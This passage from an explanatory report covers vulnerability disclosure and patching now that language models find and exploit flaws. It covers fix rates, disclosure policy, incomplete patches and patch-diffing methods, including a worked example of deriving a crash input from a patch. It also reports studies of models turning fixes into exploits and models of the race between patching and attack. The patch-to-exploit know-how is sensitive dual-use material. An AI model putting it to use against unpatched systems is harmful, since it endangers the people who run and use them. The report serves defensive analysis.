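| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | part of the developers' own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI-based system | selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | in bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
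| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | in bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | in bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | in bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | in bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues warn that the route alone can't explain these differences, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Age matters a great deal in a programme that is still sending reports, because a flaw reported last week counts as unfixed just like one that a maintainer has ignored for a year. Some flaws also remain unfixed because vendors decline to fix them, as they did with 14 of the 25 Project Zero flaws that had no patch (Schoen, 2022).

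Invalid reports can't fully explain the low shares. Companies on HackerOne had judged about 640 of XBOW's reports to be genuine but had fixed only 130. Language models didn't create the problem either, since syzbot's figure comes from 2019 to 2023.

Although only a low share of their reports were fixed, Anthropic's two routes led to 629 fixes, compared with 82 for Big Sleep. They also left maintainers with almost 4,500 unfixed reports.

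### What a fix costs

CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, says many of its projects already have more vulnerability reports than they can assess. Kubernetes has a better-organised process, but it is also starting to fall behind on writing and releasing fixes. Even a worthless report can take hours or days to assess. Some show only that a user with full administrator rights can do something administrators are allowed to do. CNCF asks finders to send a working demonstration and a tested fix, and tells them to expect slow action on reports without a demonstration.

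The cost model by Pesoli and colleagues can show what better reports do to this workload. The version given earlier counts only the cost of generating candidates (C_G) and checking them (C_V). A released fix also requires a patch with tests, which costs C_R, and the maintainers' time to review and ship it, which costs C_T. With N × π again standing for the number of real vulnerabilities, the formula becomes

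cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

Suppose a project receives 100 candidates that cost it nothing to generate, and someone paid $100 an hour spends two hours checking each. The checking costs $20,000. Each real finding then costs $4,000 if 5% of the candidates are real, as at curl in 2025, and about $206 if 97% are, as at wolfSSL. Suppose also that each real flaw takes ten hours to patch, review and release:

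| | 5% real | 97% real |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerabilities | 5 | 97 |
| Hours spent checking | 200 | 200 |
| Hours spent on repair | 50 | 970 |
| Total cost | $25,000 | $117,000 |
| Cost per fix | $5,000 | $1,206 |

Better reports cut the time each fix takes by about three quarters, but the project now needs almost five times as many hours in total. The same happened at curl. Pesoli and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the search should also pay for checking the results and drafting the patches before sending anything to a volunteer project.

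Figures for these costs are scarce. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from its first Firefox search, and 22 proved to be vulnerabilities. Nobody has published how many hours the checking took. Pesoli and colleagues assume half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour, which gives $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. They offer this only as a rough guide and note that organisations seldom publish searches that failed.

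### Whether reports should stay private

In private reporting, the finder keeps the flaw secret, and in exchange the maintainers respond quickly and give credit. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that maintainers no longer owe finders this treatment. He used to lead security for the Go programming language, and for years he taught new team members the opposite.

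Valsorda argues that language models have made both a finder's report and a finder's silence less valuable. Maintainers can run a model themselves, so they don't need a stranger to find possible flaws. Attackers can run one too, so a finder's silence protects users less than it did. The scarce work is now deciding which possible flaws are real, and maintainers can't rely on a stranger's judgement for that. Valsorda thinks a security inbox is now about as useful to read as a model's raw output. He would rather security teams spend their time on assessment, quick repair and prevention.

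Several people replied, and Valsorda added their comments to his post:

- Avery Pennarun expects models to leave fewer flaws in released software, after which finding one will be difficult again. He doubts that projects should change their rules for a passing phase.
- Frederik Braun says that some reports still deserve special treatment, and that projects should publish what they count as a vulnerability so that finders can meet a higher standard. Valsorda agrees.
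- William Woodruff assesses well over a dozen reports a week. Many describe a real defect with no clear effect on a typical user, so he now leans away from coordinated disclosure. He also feels free to ban people who send bad reports, because someone else will report the same flaw.
- Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, wants projects to build closer relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda isn't sure that this would pay off often enough.

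As a compromise, the blog Open Source Security proposes treating flaws of low and moderate severity as ordinary bugs. Its author estimates from experience, without data, that a report under embargo takes ten times as much effort as a bug in the public tracker. An attacker might combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, but the author replies that the same is true of ordinary bugs, and that a project can raise the severity when someone finds such a combination.

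Valsorda's case is strongest for flaws that any available model can find. Secrecy still protects users from flaws that only a restricted model can find, until attackers have an equally good one. Valsorda expects open models to catch up within one to three months, but Lbath and colleagues estimate 4 to almost 14 months, depending on the measure. Most fixes take less time than the upper estimate. A project could therefore keep severe and hard-to-find flaws private and handle the rest in public, but maintainers would first have to assess which flaws qualify, and they have no time to do that.

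### Fixes that leave the cause in place

A finder usually sends one input that triggers the flaw, and a developer can block that input without fixing the underlying mistake. The parser described earlier, for example, copies data into a 16-byte space without checking the data's length. Suppose someone reports an image file that overflows the space, and the developer adds a length check to the code that opens images. If the code that makes thumbnails uses the same copying routine, an attacker can still overflow the space through a thumbnail. This second route is a variant of the first flaw. A check inside the copying routine would have blocked both.

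One example is a flaw in the Windows helper process that lets older, 32-bit programs print on 64-bit systems. The helper would copy data to a memory address supplied by another program without checking the address. This let a program with few privileges overwrite the helper's memory and gain its greater privileges. The Zero Day Initiative published the flaw in May 2020, after Microsoft had missed the deadline. The security firm Kaspersky caught attackers using it that month, though the attackers may not have learned of it from the advisory.

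A patch Microsoft released in June required messages to give an offset, a distance from a fixed starting point, instead of an address. Suppose the starting point is 1,000 and the attacker wants to overwrite address 5,000. Instead of sending 5,000, the attacker could now send 4,000 and let the helper add the two numbers. The patch broke the old exploit, but the attacker could still choose which address to overwrite.

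Project Zero reported this in September and set a deadline of 23 December. Microsoft planned a second patch for 12 January, six days too late to qualify for the grace period, so Project Zero published the details on 23 December.

Incomplete fixes are fairly common. Li and Paxson (2017), cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes in open-source software did not fully remove the vulnerability. This count includes only failures that someone later noticed, so the true share may be higher.

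Failed fixes make up a larger share of the flaws found later than they do of all fixes. The Zero Day Initiative said in 2022 that 10 to 20% of the bugs it was buying came from incomplete patches, according to Duo's *Zero Day Initiative Changes Disclosure Policy for Faulty Patches*. This is compatible with a 7% failure rate for fixes. If 70 of 1,000 fixes fail, and finders report all 70 along with 400 unrelated flaws, about 15% of their reports concern failed fixes.

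The share is higher still among flaws that attackers use. Maddie Stone, who tracked such attacks for Project Zero, classed 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 as closely related to flaws that were already public. By mid-June 2022, she had counted at least 9 variants of patched flaws among the 18 zero-days detected so far that year, and Google's figure for the whole year was 17 of 41. An attacker who studies a weak patch knows roughly where the flaw is and how to exploit it, which saves much of the usual work. These counts cover only detected attacks, and defenders may be more likely to recognise an attack that resembles an earlier one.

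Deadlines may make weak patches more likely. In 2019 Project Zero published the details of each flaw as soon as the vendor released a patch, or after 90 days if there was none. According to Info-Tech's *Project Zero Extends Its Vulnerability Disclosure Agreement to 90 Days*, Willis complained that vendors were "papering over the cracks" instead of addressing the root cause. In 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days even when a patch came early, to give vendors time for more thorough work. It moved to the present rule a year later.

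The Zero Day Initiative instead gives vendors less time for a second attempt. Since 2022, they have had 30 days to replace a failed patch for a critical flaw that attackers are using or are about to use, 60 days for a serious flaw if the patch gives some protection, and 90 days in other cases. Gorenc's reason is that a failed patch leaves operators with the expense of installing a second one.

It is too early to tell whether language models write more thorough patches than people do. OpenAI's Defense Factory had to roll back only 0.53% of the fixes it produced for partner companies, according to Lbath and colleagues. That is far below 7%, but the two figures measure different failures. Developers roll back a patch when it breaks something, but they may not notice one that leaves the cause of a flaw in place.

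## Patch diffing and the exploitation of published fixes

Even a patch that completely removes a flaw helps attackers target machines that have not installed it. Patch diffing means comparing a program before and after a patch to learn where the flaw was and which inputs trigger it.

### From a changed check to a crash

Suppose a program uses this function to read the title of a picture:

```
1   read_title(file):
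2       space = reserve 16 bytes
3       length = next byte of file
4       if length == 0:
5           return "untitled"
6       text = next (length) bytes of file
7       copy text into space
8       title = space in capital letters
9       show title in menu
10      return title
```

The length can be anything up to 255, but line 2 reserves only 16 bytes. The patch adds two lines after line 5:

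```
        if length > 16:
            return error
```

An attacker who has only the two compiled programs, without source code or a description of the flaw, could work like this:

1. Match each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. If the program has 5,000 functions and 4,990 are identical, ten remain.
2. Isolate the changed check. Nine of the ten differ only because of unrelated edits or because the compiler arranged the instructions differently. `read_title` has a new branch that ends in an error.
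3. Infer which inputs the old version wrongly accepted. The new version refuses lengths from 17 to 255, and line 7 shows that any of them would overwrite adjacent memory.
4. Test the inference by opening a picture with a 200-byte title in both versions. If the old one crashes and the new one reports an error, the attacker has found the flaw. If both behave the same, the attacker tries another changed function.

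For open-source software, the first two steps take almost no work, because the project's public history lists the changed lines. The result is only a crash, and turning it into control over the program is a separate and usually harder job.

### Automatic exploits from Windows patches

Tools such as BinDiff and eEye's Binary Diffing Suite automated the comparison of patched and unpatched programs. They translate both versions into processor instructions and list the ones that changed, but people still had to work out what the changes meant. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated the next step, which is finding an input that fails the new check.

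In their running example, a program reads a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so any sum of 2³² or more wraps round to a small number. This happens for only three inputs, and for those the program reserves almost no memory. The patch adds a check that the sum s is larger than the input. To find an even input that fails the check, the system gives an equation solver these conditions:

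input mod 2 = 0, s = (input + 2) mod 2³², s ≤ input

The solver returns 4,294,967,294. A fuzzer trying 1,000 random numbers a second would need about 17 days on average to hit one of the three.

Real programs have many paths to the new check, and a formula that covers all of them can be too large to solve. A formula for a single recorded run is small, but that path may rule out any input that fails the check. Brumley and colleagues had to combine the two methods for two of the five flaws they tried. They followed a recorded run up to the changed function and then considered every path inside it.

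All five flaws were in Microsoft software:

| Flaw | Comparing versions | Finding an input | Effect of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server filter | 17 seconds | 12 seconds | Read protected files |
| PNG images | 27 seconds | 104 seconds | Crashed the program |
| Windows graphics | 109 seconds | 10 seconds | Crashed the program |
| Network group messages | 157 seconds | 29 seconds | Froze the computer |
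| Component used by Internet Explorer | 372 seconds | 6 seconds | Crashed the browser |

The times are for an attacker who tests all the reported changes at once on many machines. Brumley and colleagues checked two of the five results by hand because they had no automatic test for those kinds of damage.

They counted as an exploit any input that made the program break a safety rule, so a crash was enough. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that such an input was not a working exploit, and that the system automated only one of the many steps needed to build one. The objection is mostly right. For the three flaws that crashed a program, the team also gained control, but only by repeating the attack until the program happened to load at the right place in memory.

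The system also works only on patches that add a check. If the developer had fixed `read_title` by reserving 255 bytes instead of 16, the system would have had no new check to analyze, though a person reading the change would have understood it at once.

### Language models and recent patches

Brumley later helped build ExploitBench, which measures the steps the 2008 system left out. It gives a model a vulnerable build of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch, and tests for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's own code. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that every model could trigger flaws, but with the standard scaffold only Claude Mythos Preview ran its own code, which it did for 21 of 41 flaws.

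In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of how quickly models can exploit n-days. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which shipped in versions 148 and 149, and patches for the Windows kernel from January and February 2026. For Firefox, the models received the changed source code. For Windows they had only the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview got these results:

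| | Firefox JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger them | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of the exploits | not published | $15,700 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were finished in about 12 hours. These times count the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and assume the attempts run in parallel. Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse, even with their safeguards switched off. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits, and none of the public models completed one for Windows.

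Success required much more than causing a crash. A Firefox exploit counted only if it read a secret file on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one. A Windows exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the system.

The laboratory setting still made the task easier than a real attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, so the exploits did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits started from an account on the target machine, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. Xiao and colleagues also did not test finding targets, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection. These steps may not hold attackers back for long. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that in a campaign that began at the end of August, AI agents found targets and broke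 into hundreds of organisations through two recently disclosed flaws.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and turned at least one into a full exploit. Operators who postpone every patch with a low rating now take a larger risk, although triggering a flaw doesn't prove its rating wrong.

### An open-weight model attacks Firefox

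In October, Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported a similar result with the open-weight model GLM 5.3. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build an exploit. A victim only has to load a web page for the attacker to read any file on the computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

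The AI model GLM 5.3 received a Firefox version and the public code changes made after it. It had to identify which changes were security fixes, choose useful flaws and build the whole exploit chain. According to the Russian press report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), it succeeded on all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours for each.

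The published fixes supplied only part of each chain. According to the same report, the model escaped the sandbox each time by rediscovering the same unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after learning of it from the researchers. The six successes are therefore less independent than they look, because an earlier fix would have forced all six attacks to find another way out of the sandbox.

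Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on a similar attack on Chrome, which failed. In a separate test by Anthropic, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash chained two known Chrome flaws into an exploit with eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic gave the model the flaws to use, which may explain much of the difference.

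GLM 5.3 failed Hacktron's PHP2Shell test, which required it to adapt an exploit to a particular website. Copies of one Firefox release differ much less than PHP servers do, so an attacker can use the same exploit against many people. Despite these laboratory results, the public records that Lbath and colleagues examined do not yet show faster attacks.

### Fixes that are visible before release

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and a given system installing it. For Windows, it starts when Microsoft releases the patch. For Firefox, it starts earlier, because developers put fixes into a public code repository before they build the next version. The median delay between these two steps was 19 days for the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. During that time, attackers can read the fix but users can't install it.

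Open-source projects can keep fixes private until the new versions are out. PHP's developers planned to do this with the PHP2Shell fixes, but Chainguard's early release disrupted the plan.

The gap is longer still for products that contain someone else's code. Besides Chrome, V8 is part of Microsoft's Edge browser, the server software Node.js, and desktop applications such as Slack and Discord. When Chrome's developers publish a V8 fix, each product's maker has to copy it and release its own update. If a maker updates V8 once a month, its users may wait up to a month longer than Chrome's, while the public fix is available to attackers. Project Zero worries about the same problem, the upstream patch gap, in phone drivers.

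### Hiding the fix

The easiest countermeasure is to disclose little about a fix. Mozilla restricts access to reports of fixed security bugs until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). This withholds useful details such as the finder's test case. However, the models in Anthropic's study had no access to restricted reports, and the study also removed the test that developers had published with each fix. Mythos Preview still triggered 14 of the 18 flaws.

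Developers can also hide a security fix by giving it a bland description or bundling it with many unrelated changes. Finding the fix used to take an attacker hours of expert reading. If a model can assess one change for 50 cents, hiding a fix among 2,000 changes adds $1,000 to the cost of an attack. That might deter someone with a modest target, but not someone who wants to attack millions of browsers. GLM 5.3 had to identify the security fixes itself and did so for every release. Bundling several security fixes can even help attackers, because one update may then reveal several links of an exploit chain. Epoch AI advises developers not to publish fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

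Brumley and colleagues considered hiding the fix instead, by changing so many instructions in the compiled program that a comparison tool reports differences everywhere. But a better tool could compare what the code does rather than how it is written, and the extra changes might slow the program down.

All of these methods also mislead defenders. An operator who reads that an update "improves the handling of titles" has little reason to install it promptly. A developer who maintains an older version, or a product with a copied library, may leave out a fix that isn't labelled urgent. Defenders could run a model over the changes too, but an attacker needs to check only the software it wants to attack, while an operator may depend on hundreds of programs. Vagueness can also cause overreaction, as when the PHP notice of 20 October led some organisations to take whole websites offline.

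Hiding a fix is easiest to justify before users can install it, when knowing about the flaw does most of them little good. Once the update is available, a clear warning helps users decide what to install first, and attackers can work out the flaw even without one.

### Delaying the source or releasing faster

Brumley and colleagues also proposed encrypting patches before sending them out. Every computer would download the patch over a day or so, and the vendor would then broadcast a short key to unlock it for everyone at once. Attackers would get no head start over users whose download came late. But computers that were offline would miss the key, and everyone else would go without the fix while they waited, which is dangerous if someone is already exploiting the flaw. DShield's *The Patch Window is Gone* objected to such schemes because attackers can buy Windows like anyone else, so restrictions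 would mainly delay honest users. That is a good argument against requiring passwords and logins, but it is weaker against encryption because an attacker who bought Windows still couldn't read the patch early.

An open-source project could get a similar effect by keeping security fixes in a private repository until release day. This would remove only the part of the patch gap before the release, because anyone could still compare the compiled versions afterwards, as the Windows results show. The project would also lose some public review and testing. Lbath and colleagues list how to ship fixes before their code is public as an open problem.

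Faster releases shorten the same part without hiding anything. Suppose fixes become public at random times, the project releases a new version every T days, and an attacker needs d days to build an exploit. Averaged over all fixes, the attacker then has (T − d)² / 2T days with a working exploit before the fix ships, as long as d is less than T. The times for GLM 5.3 give these results:

| Time between releases | Exploit takes 12 hours | Exploit takes 48 hours |
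|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14.5 days | 13.1 days |
| 7 days | 3.0 days | 1.8 days |
| 1 day | 3 hours | none |

Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. In this model, the change cuts the attacker's time by about four fifths or more. Some time remains, and GLM 5.3's six successes came from releases spread over less than six weeks. Lbath and colleagues say nobody has measured how release frequency affects real attacks. Daily releases would remove most of the remaining time, but developers would have much less time to test each one, and a product with a copied engine would stay vulnerable until its own maker applied the fix.

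## The race between installing patches and exploiting them

In laboratory tests, a language model can turn a published fix into an exploit within hours. The harm this does depends on how many machines still lack the fix when attacks begin.

### Exposure as the overlap of two curves

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with the same flaw. It takes an average of 40 days to patch a server, and attacks begin an average of 10 days after the patch comes out. If the daily chance of each event stays constant, the share of servers still unpatched after t days is e^(−t/40), and the chance that attacks have begun is 1 − e^(−t/10). Multiplying the two gives the expected number of servers exposed to attack:

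| Days after the patch | Unpatched servers | Chance that attacks have begun | Expected servers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 7 | 839 | 50% | 423 |
| 14 | 705 | 75% | 531 |
| 30 | 472 | 95% | 449 |
| 90 | 105 | nearly 100% | 105 |

If a is the average time to patch and b the average time to attack, a server spends an average of a²/(a + b) days exposed, which is 32 days when a is 40 and b is 10. If attackers halve their time to 5 days, the exposure rises to 36 days. If the company halves its own time to 20 days, the exposure falls to 13 days. Attackers who strike the moment the patch appears would raise it only to 40 days, so a company this slow can reduce its exposure by patching faster more than faster attackers can increase it.

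A few neglected machines can cause most of the exposure. Suppose the company takes an average of 10 days to patch 900 servers and 310 days to patch the 100 it has forgotten. The average across all servers is still 40 days and the median is only about 8, but the forgotten servers account for 87% of the exposure.

The example assumes that someone eventually attacks the flaw, which is true of very few flaws, and that the company doesn't hurry once attacks begin.

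### How long installation takes

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws from CISA's KEV catalogue that they had to deal with, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

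Organisations may be as diligent as before. Tenable, which supplied some of Verizon's data, says the number of KEV flaws to patch rose by nearly 50%. If an organisation fixed the same number of flaws while its list grew by 50%, the share it fixed would fall from 38% to about 25%.

The security firm Qualys, another of Verizon's data partners, tracked KEV flaws on individual machines. According to its report *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), in 2025, 85% of vulnerable machines were unpatched when CISA listed a critical flaw. That share fell to 63% after a week, 33% after 21 days and 12% after 90 days.

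Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that organisations have reached the limit of what manual patching can do. Across all KEV flaws, the share of cases still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35% in a year, while the number of cases grew by 78%. But Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated patching. Part of the growth in cases also came from covering more organisations, which have their own staff to patch their flaws, so the 78% figure overstates how much each team's work grew.

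The credit rating agency Moody's gives a much longer median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and 107 days for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). At the other extreme, Abbasi gives a median of 9 days from detection to repair. These medians can all be correct, because they measure different things:

- Moody's appears to start counting when a flaw is disclosed, while Verizon and Abbasi start when someone detects it on a system. An organisation that scans its machines once a month may detect a flaw weeks after disclosure.
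- Qualys counts each machine separately, while Verizon measures the time until a flaw is "fully patched". If a company patches nine servers in 5 days and the tenth in 60, the median per server is 5 days, but the company needs 60 days to finish.
- A median from detection to repair can include only machines that somebody has repaired. The machines that remain vulnerable appear in Qualys' survival curve but not in Abbasi's 9 days.
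- The organisations differ too. Qualys' data come from organisations that use its tools to look for unpatched machines, and they probably patch faster than most.

Automatic updates help because they can patch machines that people have forgotten about. Lbath and colleagues cite measurements of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half the machines and manual updates took 41. These figures are medians, so they don't measure how much silent updates help the slowest machines. Silent updates can't help a machine that is switched off or runs software its maker no longer supports. In companies, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

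Updates also sometimes break software. In a study of automatic security updates to the libraries that software projects depend on, developers accepted 65% of the updates, and 3% stopped the software from building. An operator who tests every update before installing it avoids some of these failures but stays exposed to the old flaw for longer.

### Why measures of attack speed disagree

Time to exploit is the time from a stated starting point to the first observed attack, and it is negative if the attack came before that point. Mandiant measures from the release of the patch, and its mean fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 and −1 day in 2024. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025. The security firm Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* (2026) instead gives the mean and median time from the publication of a CVE record to the flaw's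 listing in the KEV catalogue, for flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10.

| | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Mean fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to about −7 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication | KEV listing | Median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, mean from 61 to 28.5 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | KEV listing within 90 days | Median between 2 and 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |

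Lbath and colleagues also cite the security firm VulnCheck, which found no change in the share of exploited flaws that attackers first used on or before the day of disclosure.

Part of the disagreement comes from using means. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 100 days before it. The median is 3 days, but the mean is −7.3. Such outliers do occur. According to Qualys, attackers had an exploit for a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR 110 days before the flaw was disclosed. A mean of −7 therefore doesn't show that attackers usually exploit flaws before the patch. The mean also combines zero-day attacks, which operators can't prevent by patching faster, with n-day attacks, which they can.

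Qualys reports that organisations were slower than attackers for 88% of 52 exploited flaws. That figure includes 29 flaws that nobody could have patched in time, because attackers had used 26 of them before disclosure and three more on the day itself. Organisations were slower for about 17 of the other 23. The sample also favours well-known flaws, because Qualys chose those whose exploitation dates were fully documented.

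Time to exploit also depends on which event counts as the first exploitation. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the patch, but CISA did not list the flaws until a confirmed attack some days after the patch. The same flaw could therefore have a time to exploit of −4 days in one series and a positive time in another.

Recent flaws can also make attacks look faster than they are. Suppose attackers exploit half of each year's flaws after 10 days and the other half after 400, a mean of 205 days. Someone who looks at this year's flaws in December will see only the attacks that took 10 days, so the mean will appear to have fallen from 205 days to 10 even though attackers are no faster.

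Lbath and colleagues avoid this by counting only flaws listed within 90 days and leaving out records less than 104 days old, so flaws from every year have the same time to be attacked. Their cutoff may also explain why Rapid7 found a fall and they did not. Rapid7's mean of 61 days implies that its data include some very long delays. Its median would fall if attackers stopped returning to old flaws, or if recent flaws had not yet had time to be exploited late.

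The stable median is good evidence against a dramatic change since 2022 in how soon CISA lists newly disclosed flaws, but weaker evidence about how fast attacks happen. If attackers now need four hours instead of two days, but CISA still takes three days to confirm an attack, the delay falls only from 5 days to just over 3, still within the range of 2 to 5 days. Some attacks certainly happen within four hours. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents first ran code on a real target in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

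Public exploit code has not appeared sooner either. Lbath and colleagues found that it appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. But criminals have little reason to publish their exploits. Mandiant's mean time to exploitation had fallen to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so models can't explain most of the long-term decline.

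### Few disclosed flaws are ever exploited

According to Help Net Security, Google observed attackers exploiting 141 vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. But only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 was known to have been exploited. Based on Lbath and colleagues' count of CVE records, the share for 2025 was roughly one in 375, so exploitation grew somewhat more slowly than disclosure.

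Most exploited flaws were zero-days. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that Google had seen since 2021. In 2026, zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11, while n-days, the other exploited flaws, rose from about 3 a month to between 6 and 7.

Google suggests that attackers may be using language models to turn patches and public announcements into exploits. That is possible, but the number of disclosed flaws also doubled during 2026, so attackers would have exploited about twice as many n-days even if they had exploited the same small share of flaws as before.

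The figure of one in 431 is probably too low, because it counts only attacks that someone noticed, and some flaws from this summer will be exploited later. Even if the true share were five times higher, nearly 99% of flaws would go unexploited. An operator who could tell which flaws would be exploited would save a great deal of work.

Severity scores alone don't narrow down which patches to install enough. Rapid7 counted 146 exploited flaws with a score of at least 7 in 2025, or 0.8% of all flaws scoring that high. An operator who patched only flaws scoring 7 or higher would still install over a hundred patches for every exploited flaw, and would miss any exploited flaw with a lower score.

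Because exploitation is rare, even a better filter can flag mostly flaws that will never be exploited. Suppose 100 of 43,100 flaws will be exploited, and a scoring system flags 5% of all flaws, including 80 of the 100. The operator now has to patch only 2,155 flaws, about one in 27 of which will be exploited. The other 20 that will be exploited are among the nearly 41,000 the operator has postponed. Whether postponing those patches is worth the risk depends on how much effort patching takes and how much damage a break-in would do.

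Waiting for the KEV listing would give far fewer false alarms, but the listing comes after an attack. Other attackers can also follow quickly. Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software for accessing computers remotely, and Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven.

Google advises organisations to use information about current attacks to prioritise patches, instead of patching everything without priorities. Lbath and colleagues advise applying updates by default. The two recommendations suit different software. A browser update can fix hundreds of flaws in one installation and requires a restart, so prioritising the flaws would be wasted effort. A hospital that has to interrupt a service and test several connected systems for each patch has good reason to prioritise. It should begin with exposed devices such as firewalls, because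 the average of one in 431 includes both these devices and software that attackers rarely target.

### A model in which attackers multiply

The two-curve example tracks only whether attacks have begun. Cosandal and colleagues instead model a number of attackers that grows while a flaw stays unpatched, as happened with BeyondTrust. They combine a queue of flaws waiting for repair with a branching process, a standard model of populations in which each member can produce new ones.

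1. New flaws appear at random, at an average rate γ.
2. Defenders find each flaw at rate δ, so the average time to find it is 1/δ.
3. Defenders patch the flaws they have found one at a time, in order of discovery, at rate μ. Including the wait, this takes an average of 1/(μ − γ).
4. Attackers arrive independently at rate λ₀, and each active attacker attracts others at rate λ.
5. Each attacker exploits the flaw at rate θ and then leaves. The number of attackers thus tends to grow at rate κ = λ − θ.

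Step 3 shows that when a team is busy, a small increase in new flaws makes repairs much slower. With μ = 1 and γ = 0.8 per day, a flaw takes an average of 5 days from discovery to repair. If new flaws arrive an eighth more often, at γ = 0.9 per day, the average doubles to 10 days.

The defenders keep the expected number of exploits per flaw finite only if κ is smaller than both δ and μ − γ. After a long time t, the share of flaws still unpatched falls roughly as e^(−rt), where r is the smaller of δ and μ − γ, while the expected number of attackers on each unpatched flaw grows as e^(κt). Their product, e^((κ − r)t), shrinks only if κ is less than r. Otherwise, most flaws still attract few attacks, but the rare ones that stay unpatched for a very long time attract so many that the average is infinite.

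Cosandal and colleagues illustrate this with γ = 0.8, μ = 1, δ = 0.25, λ = λ₀ = 0.4 and θ = 0.25. Attackers grow at 0.15, below the discovery rate of 0.25 and the effective patching rate of 0.2, and the average flaw suffers 34 exploits. They then suppose that AI doubles λ, λ₀, δ and μ:

| | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth, λ − θ | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate, δ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
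| Effective patching rate, μ − γ | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | infinite |

Patching now has plenty of spare capacity, but attackers multiply faster than defenders find flaws. Putting all effort into faster patching would not have prevented this. If a unit of discovery costs the same as a unit of patching, the best split of a fixed budget makes δ equal to μ − γ.

The result depends heavily on what stays fixed. Attacker growth more than triples in the example because attackers recruit twice as fast but take as long as before to exploit the flaw and leave. If AI also doubled θ, the rate at which they exploit and leave, growth would be 0.3 and the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, fewer than the original 34. But this drop depends on the unrealistic assumption that attackers leave after one target, when a real attacker can use a working exploit on many.

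The average also cannot be infinite in practice, because the number of machines to attack is limited. Cosandal and colleagues give a second version in which each attacker attracts fewer newcomers as time passes. The expected number of exploits is then always finite, so the sharp threshold disappears.

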